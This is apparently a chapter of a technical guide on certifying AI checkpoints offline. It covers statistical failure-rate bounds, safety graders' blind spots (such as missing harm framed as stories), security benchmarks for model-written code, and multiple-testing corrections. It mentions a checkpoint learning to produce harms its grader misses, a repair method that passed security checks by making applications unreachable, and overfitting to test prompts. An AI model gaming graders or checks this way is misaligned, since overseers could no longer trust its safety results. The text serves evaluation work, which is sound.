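The first term uses the large set and the second uses the labelled responses. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the grader is biased. This holds exactly at every sample size, provided the labelled responses are drawn at random from the same population as the rest. A well-chosen λ also makes the estimate at least as precise as one from the human labels alone.

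The usual confidence interval around the estimate is approximate because it relies on the central limit theorem. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the approximation gets worse with few labels, and describes bootstrap methods as an alternative. Neither method helps if people and the grader both mark every response as harmless, because both intervals then have zero width. The standard intervals also assume a sample size fixed in advance. According to *CELEUS* (2026), a developer who keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good therefore needs a different method.

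An exact bound is possible because every failure is either flagged or missed, so the failure rate is at most the flag rate plus the rate of missed failures among all responses. With no flags in 10,000 responses, the first part is at most 0.04 percent. If people read 300 other responses and find no missed failures, the second part is at most 1.22 percent. The total is 1.26 percent, and almost all of it comes from the 300 human labels, so a million more machine grades would barely change it. Those 300 labels alone would give a bound of 0.99 percent, because δ would not have to be split between two bounds.

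Machine grades improve precision much more when failures are common. For example, a grader might have 90 percent sensitivity and a 10 percent false-alarm rate, and supply 10,000 machine grades alongside 300 human labels. At a failure rate of 20 percent, prediction-powered inference with the best λ is then about as precise as 620 human labels. At a failure rate of 1 percent, it is only as precise as about 320, because the grader raises eleven false alarms for every real failure it catches. The method is therefore well suited to measuring the failure rate of a poor checkpoint but adds little when certifying a good one.

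### How safety graders err

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested four open graders on 100 responses, half of which a majority of three people had judged unsafe. A language model then rewrote the responses in other styles, and a human annotator confirmed that the rewriting had almost never changed whether a response was harmful.

| Grader | Missed failures, original | Missed failures, storytelling style | False alarms, original |
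|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% |
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% |

The HarmBench grader missed three times as many unsafe responses when they were written as stories. A formal news style doubled its misses to 24 percent, while bullet points made little difference. The test used only 50 unsafe responses, so WildGuard's 2 percent miss rate is a single response, and a difference of 2 percentage points is not meaningful.

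The style of a checkpoint's responses can determine whether it passes. The HarmBench grader caught 44 of the 50 unsafe responses in their original style, which would give the 520-prompt run an upper bound of 0.93 percent. It caught 32 in storytelling style, which would raise the bound to 1.44 percent. The higher bound is the relevant one for a checkpoint that tends to put harmful content into fiction.

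*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is a much larger audit of 6,642 human-labelled responses. The researchers attacked four open-weight models with five methods, using 100 requests from HarmBench. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the graders' accuracy was often close to chance. For plain harmful requests without an attack, the HarmBench grader was right about 45 percent of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's responses and 58 percent on a larger Gemma model's. Accuracy also varied with the kind of harm. Taking a vote among graders did not reliably fix the errors, because on several requests nearly all the graders gave the same wrong answer.

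People labelled only responses that a StrongREJECT grader had already flagged, which left out nearly all the plain refusals that any grader gets right, so these results don't show that graders are right only half the time in ordinary use. By the paper's counts, people judged 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses, or 22 percent, to be harmful (the text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses). This is strong evidence that graders can greatly exaggerate the success of attacks, but weak evidence about how often they miss harmful responses, since the data leave out those that the first grader missed.

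A grader can miss most failures in live use. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied agents that handle transactions over several turns of conversation and found that the grader caught about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. On one dataset, it flagged nothing. The paper concludes that a flag rate near zero is uninformative about the true defect rate, because reweighting can't recover that rate when the flags are missing.

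That is right for an estimate of the failure rate but too strong for an upper bound. If the developer knew that the sensitivity was at least 20 percent, 520 unflagged responses would still put an upper bound of 2.9 percent on the failure rate. The conclusion holds if the developer has no lower bound on the sensitivity, since the sensitivity might then be zero.

Human labels contain mistakes too. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the researchers reviewed 90 of their purchased labels and agreed with 95 percent of them on whether the response was harmful. That is good agreement for most purposes, but if people disagree about one response in twenty, a claim that fewer than one in a hundred is harmful depends heavily on who decides what counts as harmful.

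### Using the same grader on a new checkpoint

The labelled failures often come from earlier models, because a good checkpoint produces too few of its own. The correction is then valid only if the grader catches the same share of the new checkpoint's failures as it does of the earlier models' failures.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how much a grader's quality changes with the model it grades, using s − f, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, Mistral Large scored 0.09 when grading one small open-weight model and 0.38 when grading another. On mathematics questions the scores were 0.40 and 0.52, a gap that could be due to chance.

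These tests measured correct answers rather than harm, but the arithmetic is the same for safety. The correction divides by s − f, which is small when the grader is poor, so a poor grader magnifies errors in the measured rates the most. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, reusing the grader's error rates from one model for another made the better model appear worse with high confidence. In a simulation with a large gap between models, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

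A grader may well do worse on a newer checkpoint, for two reasons. Safety training removes the obvious failures first, so the remaining ones are likely to be subtler. And if the developer also used the grader to train the model, the model may have learned to produce the kinds of harmful responses the grader misses. If the grader's sensitivity fell from 80 to 40 percent, the bound in the running example would double from 0.72 to 1.44 percent, even though the run would still have no flags.

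Fiedler recommends measuring the grader's quality separately for each model before sharing error rates between them, although this reduces the number of labels saved. Separate measurement may still be impractical for a checkpoint that rarely fails. The developer can provoke failures with stronger attacks and label those, but they may differ from the failures that the stored prompts would produce. It is safer to assume a deliberately low sensitivity, and the certificate should state this assumption.

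### Certifying the grader itself

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) gives an upper bound on a grader's overall error rate, counting missed failures and false alarms together. The bound is calculated from the same labelled examples that trained the grader. Error on those examples normally understates the true error rate, because a model can memorise them. PAC-Bayes theory therefore adds a penalty that grows with the complexity of what the model learned and shrinks with the number of examples.

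Lamb and colleagues measure complexity as the number of bits needed to describe the trained changes to an existing safety grader. They train only a few adjustable numbers, then round and compress them. The changes to an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard can take as few as 80 bits to store. A grader changed this little can't memorise thousands of training examples, so its training error is a fairly reliable guide to its error on new ones.

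They trained five graders on each of four datasets. The table gives the range across the five graders for the most compressed method, with bounds that hold at a 5 percent error level.

| Dataset | Labelled examples | Error rate on test data | Certified upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
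| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

A standard fine-tuning method, which changes far more parameters, usually had lower error rates on test data, but its certified bound on the error rate was 100 percent in every case. On BeaverTails, the compressed graders had error rates 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than the standard ones.

An alternative is to set some labelled examples aside and count the grader's errors on them. Lamb and colleagues found that this gave tighter bounds than their own method once they held out about 10 percent of the two small datasets, or 1 percent of Aegis. On BeaverTails the two approaches stayed within 3 percentage points of each other. Their method is therefore most useful when labels are too scarce to set any aside.

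The guarantee assumes that the model being graded, its sampling settings, its system prompt and the mix of prompts all stay fixed. A new checkpoint breaks this assumption, so the developer has to recompute the bound using labelled responses from that checkpoint. The method therefore doesn't justify applying a grader's error rates from one checkpoint to the next.

A bound on overall error also does little to constrain sensitivity when failures are rare. If 1 percent of responses are harmful, a grader that marks everything as harmless has an error rate of only 1 percent and a sensitivity of zero. The failure rate can't exceed the flag rate plus the grader's error rate. Even if the best certified bound on grader error, 16.9 percent, applied to the 520 unflagged responses, the failure rate could still be as high as about 17.5 percent, at a combined error level of 10 percent.

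## How is the safety of model-written code tested offline?

Graders of red-team responses have to judge whether the text would help a wrongdoer. Model-written code is easier to test in one respect, because the developer can also run it and see whether an attack works.

The procedure is similar to the one for the 520 red-team prompts. The developer gives the frozen checkpoint a fixed set of coding tasks, stores the code it writes, and examines that code on an isolated machine with no real users or data. The task descriptions usually don't mention security, since people who ask for code often don't either. A program fails if it has a vulnerability, which is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Researchers usually sort vulnerabilities by the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of the mistakes that cause them. The stored programs are only a sample of what the checkpoint might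 write. BEAVER, a method that needs more computation, uses the model's token probabilities to bound the probability of insecure code.

### Searching the code for flaws

Suppose a checkpoint writes a page that looks up customers by name. The page's code builds a command in SQL, a database language, by inserting whatever the visitor types between two quotation marks. This works for a name like "Smith", but if the visitor types a quotation mark followed by a condition that is always true, the quotation mark ends the name early, the database treats the condition as part of the command, and the page lists every customer. This attack is called SQL injection. The usual fix is to send the name separately from the command, so that the database never treats it as part of the command.

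A static analyser can find this flaw by matching patterns in the code, without running the program. It breaks the code down into calls, arguments and assignments, and a rule flags any database call whose command is built by joining pieces of text. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) explains that Bandit and Semgrep, two free analysers, work roughly this way. This simple rule also flags a harmless program that joins two fixed pieces of text, and it may miss a program that assembles the command in one function and sends it from another.

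Taint analysis avoids some of these errors by tracing where data goes. The analyser has a list of sources, where outside data enters the program, and a list of sinks, where that data could do damage. It marks the visitor's text as untrusted, follows it through each assignment and function call, and raises an alert if it reaches the database command without passing through a step that makes it safe. GitHub's CodeQL does this by turning the program into a database that includes a graph of its data flows. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes how users then run queries on that database, each aimed at a particular kind of weakness.

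A list of sources and sinks that suits one application may also be wrong for another. And pattern rules cannot match a missing line, so they miss the flaw when only staff should see the customer page but the checkpoint's code doesn't check who is logged in.

### Attacking the running program

A security test starts the program and attacks it. For the customer page, the test would submit the malicious name and check whether the page returns other customers' records.

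*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known benchmark of this kind. It has 28 scenarios, each describing a web application's backend, the part that runs on the server. A model writes each backend in 14 programming frameworks, which makes 392 tasks. The benchmark runs functional tests to check that the application does what the description asks, then runs exploits, or working attacks, to see if they can break it.

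*AutoBaxBuilder* (Von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), which extends BaxBench, compares the two approaches. An analyser's rules work on any program in a language it supports, while each task needs new attacks. But analysers both miss flaws and raise false alarms, whereas a successful attack demonstrates a real flaw. A failed attack shows only that this attack didn't work, so the share of programs that survive the attacks is an upper limit on the share that are secure.

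Writing a BaxBench scenario by hand took about three hours. AutoBaxBuilder has language models write the scenario, tests and attacks in under two hours for less than $4, and a person then spends about 15 minutes checking them. It keeps an attack only if it succeeds against a vulnerable version of a program and fails against a repaired one. On BaxBench's own scenarios, the experts' attacks had set an upper limit on how secure the code could be, and the generated attacks lowered that limit.

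Badly written security tests can be worse than an analyser. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (LSCBench) partly from an existing collection of real vulnerabilities, and found that many of the collection's tests searched the program's text instead of attacking the program. Some programs could pass by mentioning the fix in a comment. They rewrote the tests, then pasted each fix into the vulnerable program as a comment and dropped any task if that program passed its new tests.

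### How often are the analysers right?

In 2021 Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues published *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, an early study of GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' code. They checked its completions in security-relevant situations with CodeQL and manual inspection, and found about 40 percent vulnerable. Meta's CyberSecEval used only an analyser, the Insecure Code Detector, so it could easily test many models on hundreds of cases.

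Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues checked the detector by labelling 50 completions by hand in each programming language. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023) reports that 96 percent of the programs the detector flagged were vulnerable (its precision) and that it flagged 79 percent of the vulnerable programs (its recall, called sensitivity in the previous section). The setting favoured the detector, because the researchers had built the test cases from code that it flagged.

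Precision can also be high when the analyser is useless. If 80 percent of programs are vulnerable, an analyser that flags programs at random has a precision of about 80 percent. Precision therefore has to be compared with the share of all programs that are vulnerable.

Lunghi and colleagues made that comparison for Semgrep and Bandit on three Python benchmarks. The table gives their results for working programs written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

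| Benchmark | How the study judged security | Vulnerable | Flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | Security tests | 62.0% | 3.5% | 75.0% | 4.2% |
| BaxBench (Python) | Attacks | 41.0% | 34.3% | 38.6% | 32.4% |
| RiskyPy | Language-model judge | 45.5% | 89.6% | 47.6% | 93.8% |

On SecEvalPlus, a developer who relied on the analysers would report a failure rate of 3.5 percent, whereas the security tests found 62 percent. On RiskyPy, the analysers caught nearly all the insecure programs, but its makers had chosen tasks that analysers flag. By these figures, the analysers also flagged about 86 percent of the secure programs.

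The errors are hardest to correct for in the BaxBench result, where the percentages imply that the analysers flagged about 36 percent of the secure applications and 32 percent of the vulnerable ones. The correction for grading errors can't be applied here because it needs a grader that flags vulnerable applications more often than secure ones. Much of the problem came from one rule, which flags applications that accept connections on every network address. BaxBench's specification requires applications to do this so that the tests can reach them.

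People don't always agree on which programs are vulnerable. To validate RiskyPy's language-model judge, Lunghi and colleagues asked two experienced engineers to label the same 50 programs, and their labels matched on 33. One engineer labeled 20 programs insecure and the other labeled 33, so the sample's failure rate is 40 or 66 percent, depending on whose labels are used. The judge agreed with each engineer on slightly over 70 percent of the programs.

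Analysers often disagree. Researchers checked 44 samples of model-written code for *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) and found that CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit each missed vulnerabilities in 12 to 19 of them. In an example from *PurpCode* (2025) by Liu, Diwan and colleagues, CodeQL flagged an unassigned variable but missed a flaw that could let an attacker exhaust the machine's resources, which Amazon's CodeGuru found. Running several analysers catches more flaws, but agreement between them may be weak evidence that code is safe. Semgrep and Bandit share rules for the most common patterns, so a program that gets past one will often get past the other.

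An analyser also becomes less reliable for grading code once it has been used to generate it. Lunghi and colleagues' Steering method runs Semgrep after each line, discards flagged code and adds the alert to the prompt. On RiskyPy, it raised the share of DeepSeek's programs that worked and had no alerts from 10.0 to 57.1 percent, but the share that worked and were considered secure by the judge rose only from 52.5 to 64.4 percent. A developer who uses an analyser in training or generation should therefore certify the checkpoint with something else, preferably attacks.

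### Results for coding agents

BaxBench's main measure is the share of tasks on which the code works and no attack succeeds. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, quotes BaxBench's published result of 56.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. The rate rises to 68.6 percent if the prompt names the weaknesses the attacks will target.

LSCBench is newer and harder. Each of its 150 scenarios comes from a real vulnerability and has three versions, in which the agent fills in the functions that contained the flaw, rewrites the affected files, or rebuilds a larger part of the repository (the project's full code). Hidden tests check whether the code works and whether the original vulnerability has returned. Wu and colleagues ran six leading agents of 2026 once on each of the 450 tasks.

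| Model | Works and secure | Works but vulnerable | Vulnerable among working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 25.1% | 66.0% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 64.4% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 67.3% | 75.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 65.8% | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 55.6% | 75.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.4% | 74.9% | 82.0% |

Every task in the benchmark is built around a place where human programmers had made a serious mistake, and for most of them the researchers picked vulnerabilities with large fixes in large projects. These rates therefore don't mean that three quarters of the code people get from these models is vulnerable.

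The agents did best on memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list, where they produced working and secure code 34 percent of the time. For flaws that reveal information to the wrong people, the figure was 0.7 percent. Wu and colleagues think the results differ because a careful programmer checks the length of a list anyway, whereas an agent can't tell from the task which data the program should withhold.

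Farinha argues that a model may score low either because it cannot write a secure version of the program or because it has not inferred that security was wanted. The second explanation accounts for a good part of the LSCBench results. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.7 to 46.2 percent, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose by only about one point. A vulnerable program is a failure under either explanation, but a developer whose product always adds such a sentence should test the checkpoint with it.

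### A certificate from LSCBench

Suppose a developer wants to certify Claude Fable 5 from this result and counts a task as a failure unless the code both works and passes the security tests. The model failed 337 of 450 tasks, which gives a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate of about 78 percent at δ = 5 percent. But this bound assumes the tasks are independent, and they aren't, because each of the 150 vulnerabilities is used in three tasks. The simplest remedy is to choose one version of each task beforehand. With the repository version, the model failed 110 of 150 tasks, and the bound would be about 79 percent.

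The developer could certify only that this model, run in the Claude Code agent at maximum effort without network access or a security reminder, fails on at most 79 percent of repository tasks of this kind. Even this claim assumes that the hidden tests are accurate and that the 150 scenarios behave like a random sample, although experts picked them to balance languages and cover the most serious weaknesses. Any sensible risk limit would be far below 79 percent, so the checkpoint doesn't pass.

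Even a model that never fails could not be certified to a 1 percent limit on one version of LSCBench, because zero failures on 150 independent tasks gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 2.0 percent. Zero failures on BaxBench's 392 tasks would give a bound of 0.76 percent if the tasks were independent. But they cover 28 scenarios in 14 frameworks each, and if a model's results on each scenario were the same in every framework, the benchmark would amount to 28 trials and the bound would be 10 percent.

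### When the code doesn't run

An application that never starts resists every attack. If a developer counts only successful attacks, broken code looks safe.

A model can produce working but vulnerable code on fewer tasks because more of its code fails, as the LSCBench table shows. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced such code on 55.6 percent of tasks, the lowest share of the six models in the table, compared with 66.0 percent for Claude Fable 5. But DeepSeek's code failed the functional tests on about a quarter of tasks, compared with 9 percent for Claude's. Among working programs, DeepSeek's were vulnerable slightly more often.

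Lunghi and colleagues found a more extreme case when they tested FDSP, an existing method in which a model repairs its code until Bandit reports no issues. On BaxBench's Python tasks, FDSP cut the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's applications that attackers could exploit from 32.1 percent to zero, but it also cut the share that worked from 65.9 to 2.4 percent. It did this mainly by changing the address on which the applications accept connections, so that neither users nor attackers could reach them.

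Requiring code to be both working and secure removes any advantage from writing broken code. But this measure also treats a harmless bug the same as a security vulnerability, so a checkpoint that fails on 10 percent of tasks might never have written a working program that was vulnerable. The share of working programs that are vulnerable is more relevant to a claim about security, since people are unlikely to deploy code that doesn't run. A developer can report both rates, along with the number of programs that worked.

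Certification also needs a rule for programs that the tests can't assess. In one of Farinha's BaxBench runs, Claude Opus 4.5 received security requirements drawn from Farinha's manual. All security tests finished on 18 of the 28 applications, and attacks succeeded against 3 of those 18. On the other 10, some tests didn't finish, in many cases because the stricter code refused the inputs that the attacks needed. The failure rate could be between 11 percent (3 of 28) and 46 percent (13 of 28). Some of those 10 applications may well have been the most secure in the set, but a certifier can't assume so. A cautious certifier would count them as failures or rewrite the attacks so that the tests can finish.

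### Programs, tasks and lines

Programs written for the same task are no more independent than repeated responses to one prompt. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) used 1,080 programs, ten for each of 108 tasks. If all of them had been secure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.28 percent counting programs but 2.7 percent counting tasks. The second figure is safer for a claim about new tasks.

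Counting vulnerabilities per line of code is misleading. In LSCBench's function version, the code the model must fill in averages 155 lines in the original projects. Claude Fable 5 wrote working but vulnerable code on 107 of 150 tasks, or about 4.6 per thousand lines. In the repository version, the average is 4,120 lines and the model wrote such code on 93 tasks, or 0.15 per thousand lines. By this measure the model looks 30 times safer when it writes more code, although the share of vulnerable tasks only fell from 71 to 62 percent.

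This happens because each task's tests check for one known vulnerability, no matter how much code the agent writes. Extra lines increase the denominator, but nobody has checked them for other flaws. Lines are also far from independent trials, since one decision about how to handle user input can affect hundreds of them.

### Flaws outside the task

*RealSec-bench* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for using synthetic data or simplified scenarios that lack complex dependencies between files, and it includes BaxBench among the simplified ones. Real projects have such dependencies, which can determine whether code is safe.

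One LSCBench task comes from LocalAI, a program for running AI models on one's own machine. The agent must complete a function that fetches a file from a given address. All six models wrote code that would let a user read any file on the server, including the list of user accounts. The official fix allows only files in the folder where LocalAI stores models. Nothing inside the function indicates that rule, and an isolated task would have no such folder to protect.

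Surrounding code can also lead a model to write worse code. GPT-5.6 Sol produced working and secure code on 20 percent of tasks when it filled gaps in existing files and on 31 percent when it rebuilt a larger part of the project. Wu and colleagues suggest that existing code leads the model to reproduce the original flawed design, while a model that starts afresh chooses its own checks. If so, testing a checkpoint only on self-contained programs could make it look safer than it is when editing existing code.

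Other flaws come from the packages a program uses. In another LSCBench task, Kimi K3 rebuilt a service that imports configuration files. The service passed all 14 functional tests and 33 checks the model had written, but it loaded the files with the SnakeYAML library's default settings. Those settings let an uploaded file make the server run an attacker's code, and the attacks in all four security tests succeeded. Later versions of SnakeYAML refuse such files by default, so whether the same line is dangerous depends on the installed version. LSCBench supplied the packages and cut off the network. This makes the tests repeatable, but they can't show whether a checkpoint would choose an outdated or malicious package.

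A series of edits can also create a flaw that no single edit contains. Suppose a developer asks a model for an internal function that deletes a customer record. A week later, someone asks for a web page that calls every function in that file. The deletion function was safe when only trusted code called it, and the second request looks routine to anyone who doesn't open the file. A benchmark that restores the repository after each task will never produce this combination. To find it, a developer would have to keep the changes from each request and attack the program at the end. The whole series of edits would then count as one trial.

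## What happens when many checkpoints take the same test?

Training produces many checkpoints, and a developer may test several before choosing one to release. The more checkpoints the developer tests, the more likely it is that a bad one will pass by luck.

A checkpoint that fails on 1 percent of prompts has a 5 percent chance of passing a test that requires no failures on 299 independent prompts. If a developer tests 20 such checkpoints independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The developer could then release the one that passed and report an ordinary certificate at δ = 5 percent, even though testing 20 checkpoints this way was more likely than not to certify a bad one.

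Statisticians call the probability of at least one false certification the family-wise error rate. For m independent tests of bad candidates, it is 1 − (1 − δ)ᵐ, which approaches 1 as m grows, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out. When checkpoints from one training run take the same test, their results are not independent, because they tend to fail on the same prompts. If all 20 always failed together, the rate would stay at 5 percent. The actual rate is probably between 5 percent and the rate for independent tests, but a developer who sees no failures can't tell where.

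The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidates. It works however dependent the candidates' results are, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. With 20 candidates and a δ of 5 percent, each candidate must pass at an error level of 0.25 percent, so a limit of 1 percent requires 597 clean prompts instead of 299. The number grows slowly after that, reaching 986 for 1,000 candidates.

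The 520 clean prompts in the running example can certify a failure rate of at most 1 percent for a checkpoint chosen from up to nine candidates. If the developer chose it from 20, the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.57 to 1.15 percent, and the checkpoint no longer passes. The count has to include every checkpoint that the developer would have released after a good result, whether or not anyone reported its test.

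A developer can avoid the correction by choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and certifying only that checkpoint on another. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) uses this separation for software that monitors whether one event follows another in time, such as a nurse's response to an alarm. An AI system proposes a new monitoring rule from past data, and only outcomes recorded after the rule is chosen count towards certifying it.

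Lanotte also limits the chance of making any false certification over an unlimited series of revisions, for instance by allotting half of δ to the first, a quarter to the second, and so on. A developer who did this for successive model releases, with a total δ of 5 percent and a limit of 1 percent, would need 368 clean prompts for the first release and 988 for the tenth. Most users care about the release they are using, so giving each release its own 5 percent is also defensible, provided the developer says so.

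### When one checkpoint has to pass every category

Running many tests does not always require a correction. Suppose a checkpoint must pass a separate test in each of twelve harm categories before release, and its true failure rate on weapons requests is over the limit. It can be falsely certified only if it passes the weapons test, which happens with probability at most δ. Requiring it to pass the other eleven tests can only make release less likely, so each test can use the full δ of 5 percent.

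Requiring a checkpoint to pass in all twelve categories makes a good checkpoint more likely to fail by chance. A checkpoint that fails on 0.02 percent of prompts in every category has a 94 percent chance of getting through 299 prompts in one category without a failure, but only a 49 percent chance of doing so in all twelve.

The developer needs to apply a correction if it publishes a list of the categories the checkpoint passed. If the checkpoint's failure rate were 1 percent in all twelve categories, and the tests were independent, there would be a 46 percent chance that the list wrongly included at least one category.

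Separate tests are useful because a system can have a good overall rate and still fail every time in one category. Lanotte simulated rules that had to hold at least 90 percent of the time. He marked some events as critical, then made every response to those events fail and every other response succeed. When 1, 3 or 5 percent of events were critical, a test of the overall rate accepted the rule in all 200 runs, while a procedure that also tested the critical events separately never accepted it.

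That protection is slow when critical events are rare. With the bound Lanotte used, certifying them takes 928 successes in a row. If 1 percent of events are critical, collecting 928 of them takes 92,800 events on average. A developer with stored tests can shorten this by writing more prompts for the rare category.

### Certifying a range of settings

A developer may have only one checkpoint but many possible settings for its safeguards. For example, a filter could block every response whose harm score exceeds a threshold. A strict threshold also blocks useful responses, so the developer wants the loosest one that meets the risk limit. Testing thresholds until one passes creates the same selection problem as testing many checkpoints.

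*Learn then Test* (2021), by Angelopoulos, Bates, Candès and colleagues, gives a general procedure for this:

1. List the settings before looking at any test results.
2. For each setting, take as the null hypothesis that its failure rate is above ε.
3. Run the test and compute a p-value for each setting, which here is the chance that a setting failing at exactly ε would produce so few failures.
4. Certify settings by a rule that keeps the family-wise error rate at or below δ.

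The guarantee covers all the certified settings together, so the developer can pick whichever is most useful. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) use the method to decide when to stop sampling answers from a model. If no setting qualifies, they either reject the task or fall back on a trivial solution. A developer in the same position would withhold the checkpoint.

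The last step can use Bonferroni, but fixed-sequence testing often certifies more settings when they have a natural order. The developer orders the settings beforehand, usually with the strictest first. Each is then tested in turn at the full level δ and certified if it passes, and the procedure stops at the first that doesn't.

The table shows an invented example with five thresholds, 520 prompts, a limit of 1 percent and δ = 5 percent.

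| Threshold | Failures | p-value | Fixed sequence (p ≤ 5%) | Bonferroni (p ≤ 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 0 | 0.5% | Certified | Certified |
| Strict | 0 | 0.5% | Certified | Certified |
| Medium | 1 | 3.4% | Certified | Not certified |
| Loose | 2 | 10.8% | Not certified, stop | Not certified |
| Loosest | 1 | 3.4% | Not reached | Not certified |

The stopping rule lets every step use the full δ. The procedure can't certify any setting whose true failure rate is over the limit unless the earliest such setting in the order passes, and that setting has at most a probability δ of passing. This holds for any order chosen in advance, even if the failure rate doesn't rise steadily from one setting to the next.

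A poor order makes the procedure less useful, though. If the strictest threshold in the example had failed twice by bad luck, fixed-sequence testing would have certified nothing. *Learn then Test* therefore includes a version that starts at several points in the sequence (for example, 20 evenly spaced ones) and divides δ among them.

Developers can use a fixed sequence for checkpoints too. They would rank 20 candidates on separate prompts, test the most promising first, and move to the next only after a pass. The error rate reached 64 percent under the opposite rule, in which a developer moves to the next candidate only after a failure.

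*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) applied the Learn then Test approach to a safeguard that works while the model is writing. A second model, called a guardrail model, checks the text after each complete claim. If a claim looks too risky, the system goes back and writes it again. The main setting is how safe a claim must look to be kept.

They certified a set of these settings at an average risk of 0.10 or less, using two Llama 3.1 models and prompts from two public sets, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, with attack strings added. Every setting they evaluated stayed below 0.10 on test prompts, and stricter settings gave lower and steadier risk.

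Their proof uses a Bonferroni correction, although the settings have an obvious order and testing them in a fixed sequence might have certified more of them. The proof also assumes that the tests are independent, which is not true of tests that share prompts. The guarantee holds without that assumption, because it also follows from adding up the error levels.

The definition of risk is a more serious weakness. Kang and colleagues define a response's risk as the probability, according to the guardrail model, that it is unsafe. The same model therefore selects which claims to rewrite and scores the safety of the result. If it doesn't detect some kind of harm, it will neither remove that harm nor count it. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the quality of the risk estimator. A developer could do better by using the guardrail model only for filtering and having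 people or an unrelated grader mark the test.

### Training in response to failures

The corrections so far apply to candidates that the developer could have listed before the test. But engineers often look at the failures, retrain the model and test it again. Each new checkpoint then depends on the test prompts, and how much it depends on them determines whether any correction can work.

Suppose engineers get up to five attempts, and after each failed test they learn only that the checkpoint failed. The training plan and random seeds then determine which checkpoint they would submit at each attempt. The five candidates are in effect fixed in advance, so Bonferroni applies and 459 clean prompts are enough for a limit of 1 percent at δ = 5 percent.

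If the engineers also learn the exact number of failures, they could produce a different second checkpoint for each possible number, and the possibilities multiply with each round. Applying the same correction to every checkpoint that could arise in five rounds requires about 3,550 clean prompts.

If engineers learn which prompts failed, this argument fails no matter how many prompts the test has. Each added prompt doubles the number of possible failure lists but lowers a bad checkpoint's chance of a clean run by only 1 percent. This makes sense because the engineers could train the model to refuse exactly the prompts that failed.

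*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman, Hardt and colleagues, 2015) describes one way to release more information safely. An analyst can study a training set freely, but only an algorithm sees the holdout set. When the analyst asks for a score, the algorithm compares the results on the two sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and counts this answer toward a limit.

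In one experiment on the reusable holdout, the labels were coin flips, so no classifier could truly be right more than half the time. An analyst who used an ordinary holdout set both to select variables and to check the result measured over 60 percent accuracy. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed near 50 percent.

An analyst can use the method to answer a huge number of questions as long as few of them uncover a disagreement. Once the allowed number of disagreements is used up, the analyst needs a new holdout set. Precise answers also require many examples, since the number needed to keep every answer within a tolerance τ grows like 1/τ². For a tolerance of half a percentage point, which is coarse for a limit of 1 percent, 1/τ² is 40,000 before any further factors.

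Blum and Hardt designed *The Ladder* (2015) for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly and adjust to their scores. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. This stops entrants from climbing through many tiny, accidental improvements. With k submissions and n test examples, the error in the best reported score is at most about the cube root of ln(kn)/n, up to a constant factor. For 20 submissions, that expression is 26 percentage points with 520 prompts and 2.6 points with a million.

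Both methods are useful for comparing models with ordinary error rates, but their guarantees are too loose for certifying rare failures. A better approach is for the developer to give engineers a separate set of prompts to study freely, and to report only a pass or a fail from the certification set.

### When the prompts enter training

If the test prompts are in the training data, a clean run may be no evidence of how a checkpoint handles other requests. Suppose a developer trains a checkpoint until it refuses all 520 prompts in the running example. It will have a clean run whether it fails on 0.1 percent or 10 percent of other requests.

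Partial overlap weakens the test less if the developer can identify and exclude the affected prompts. If half of the 520 prompts had been in training, the remaining 260 would give an upper bound of 1.15 percent. If nine in ten had been, the remaining 52 would give an upper bound of 5.6 percent.

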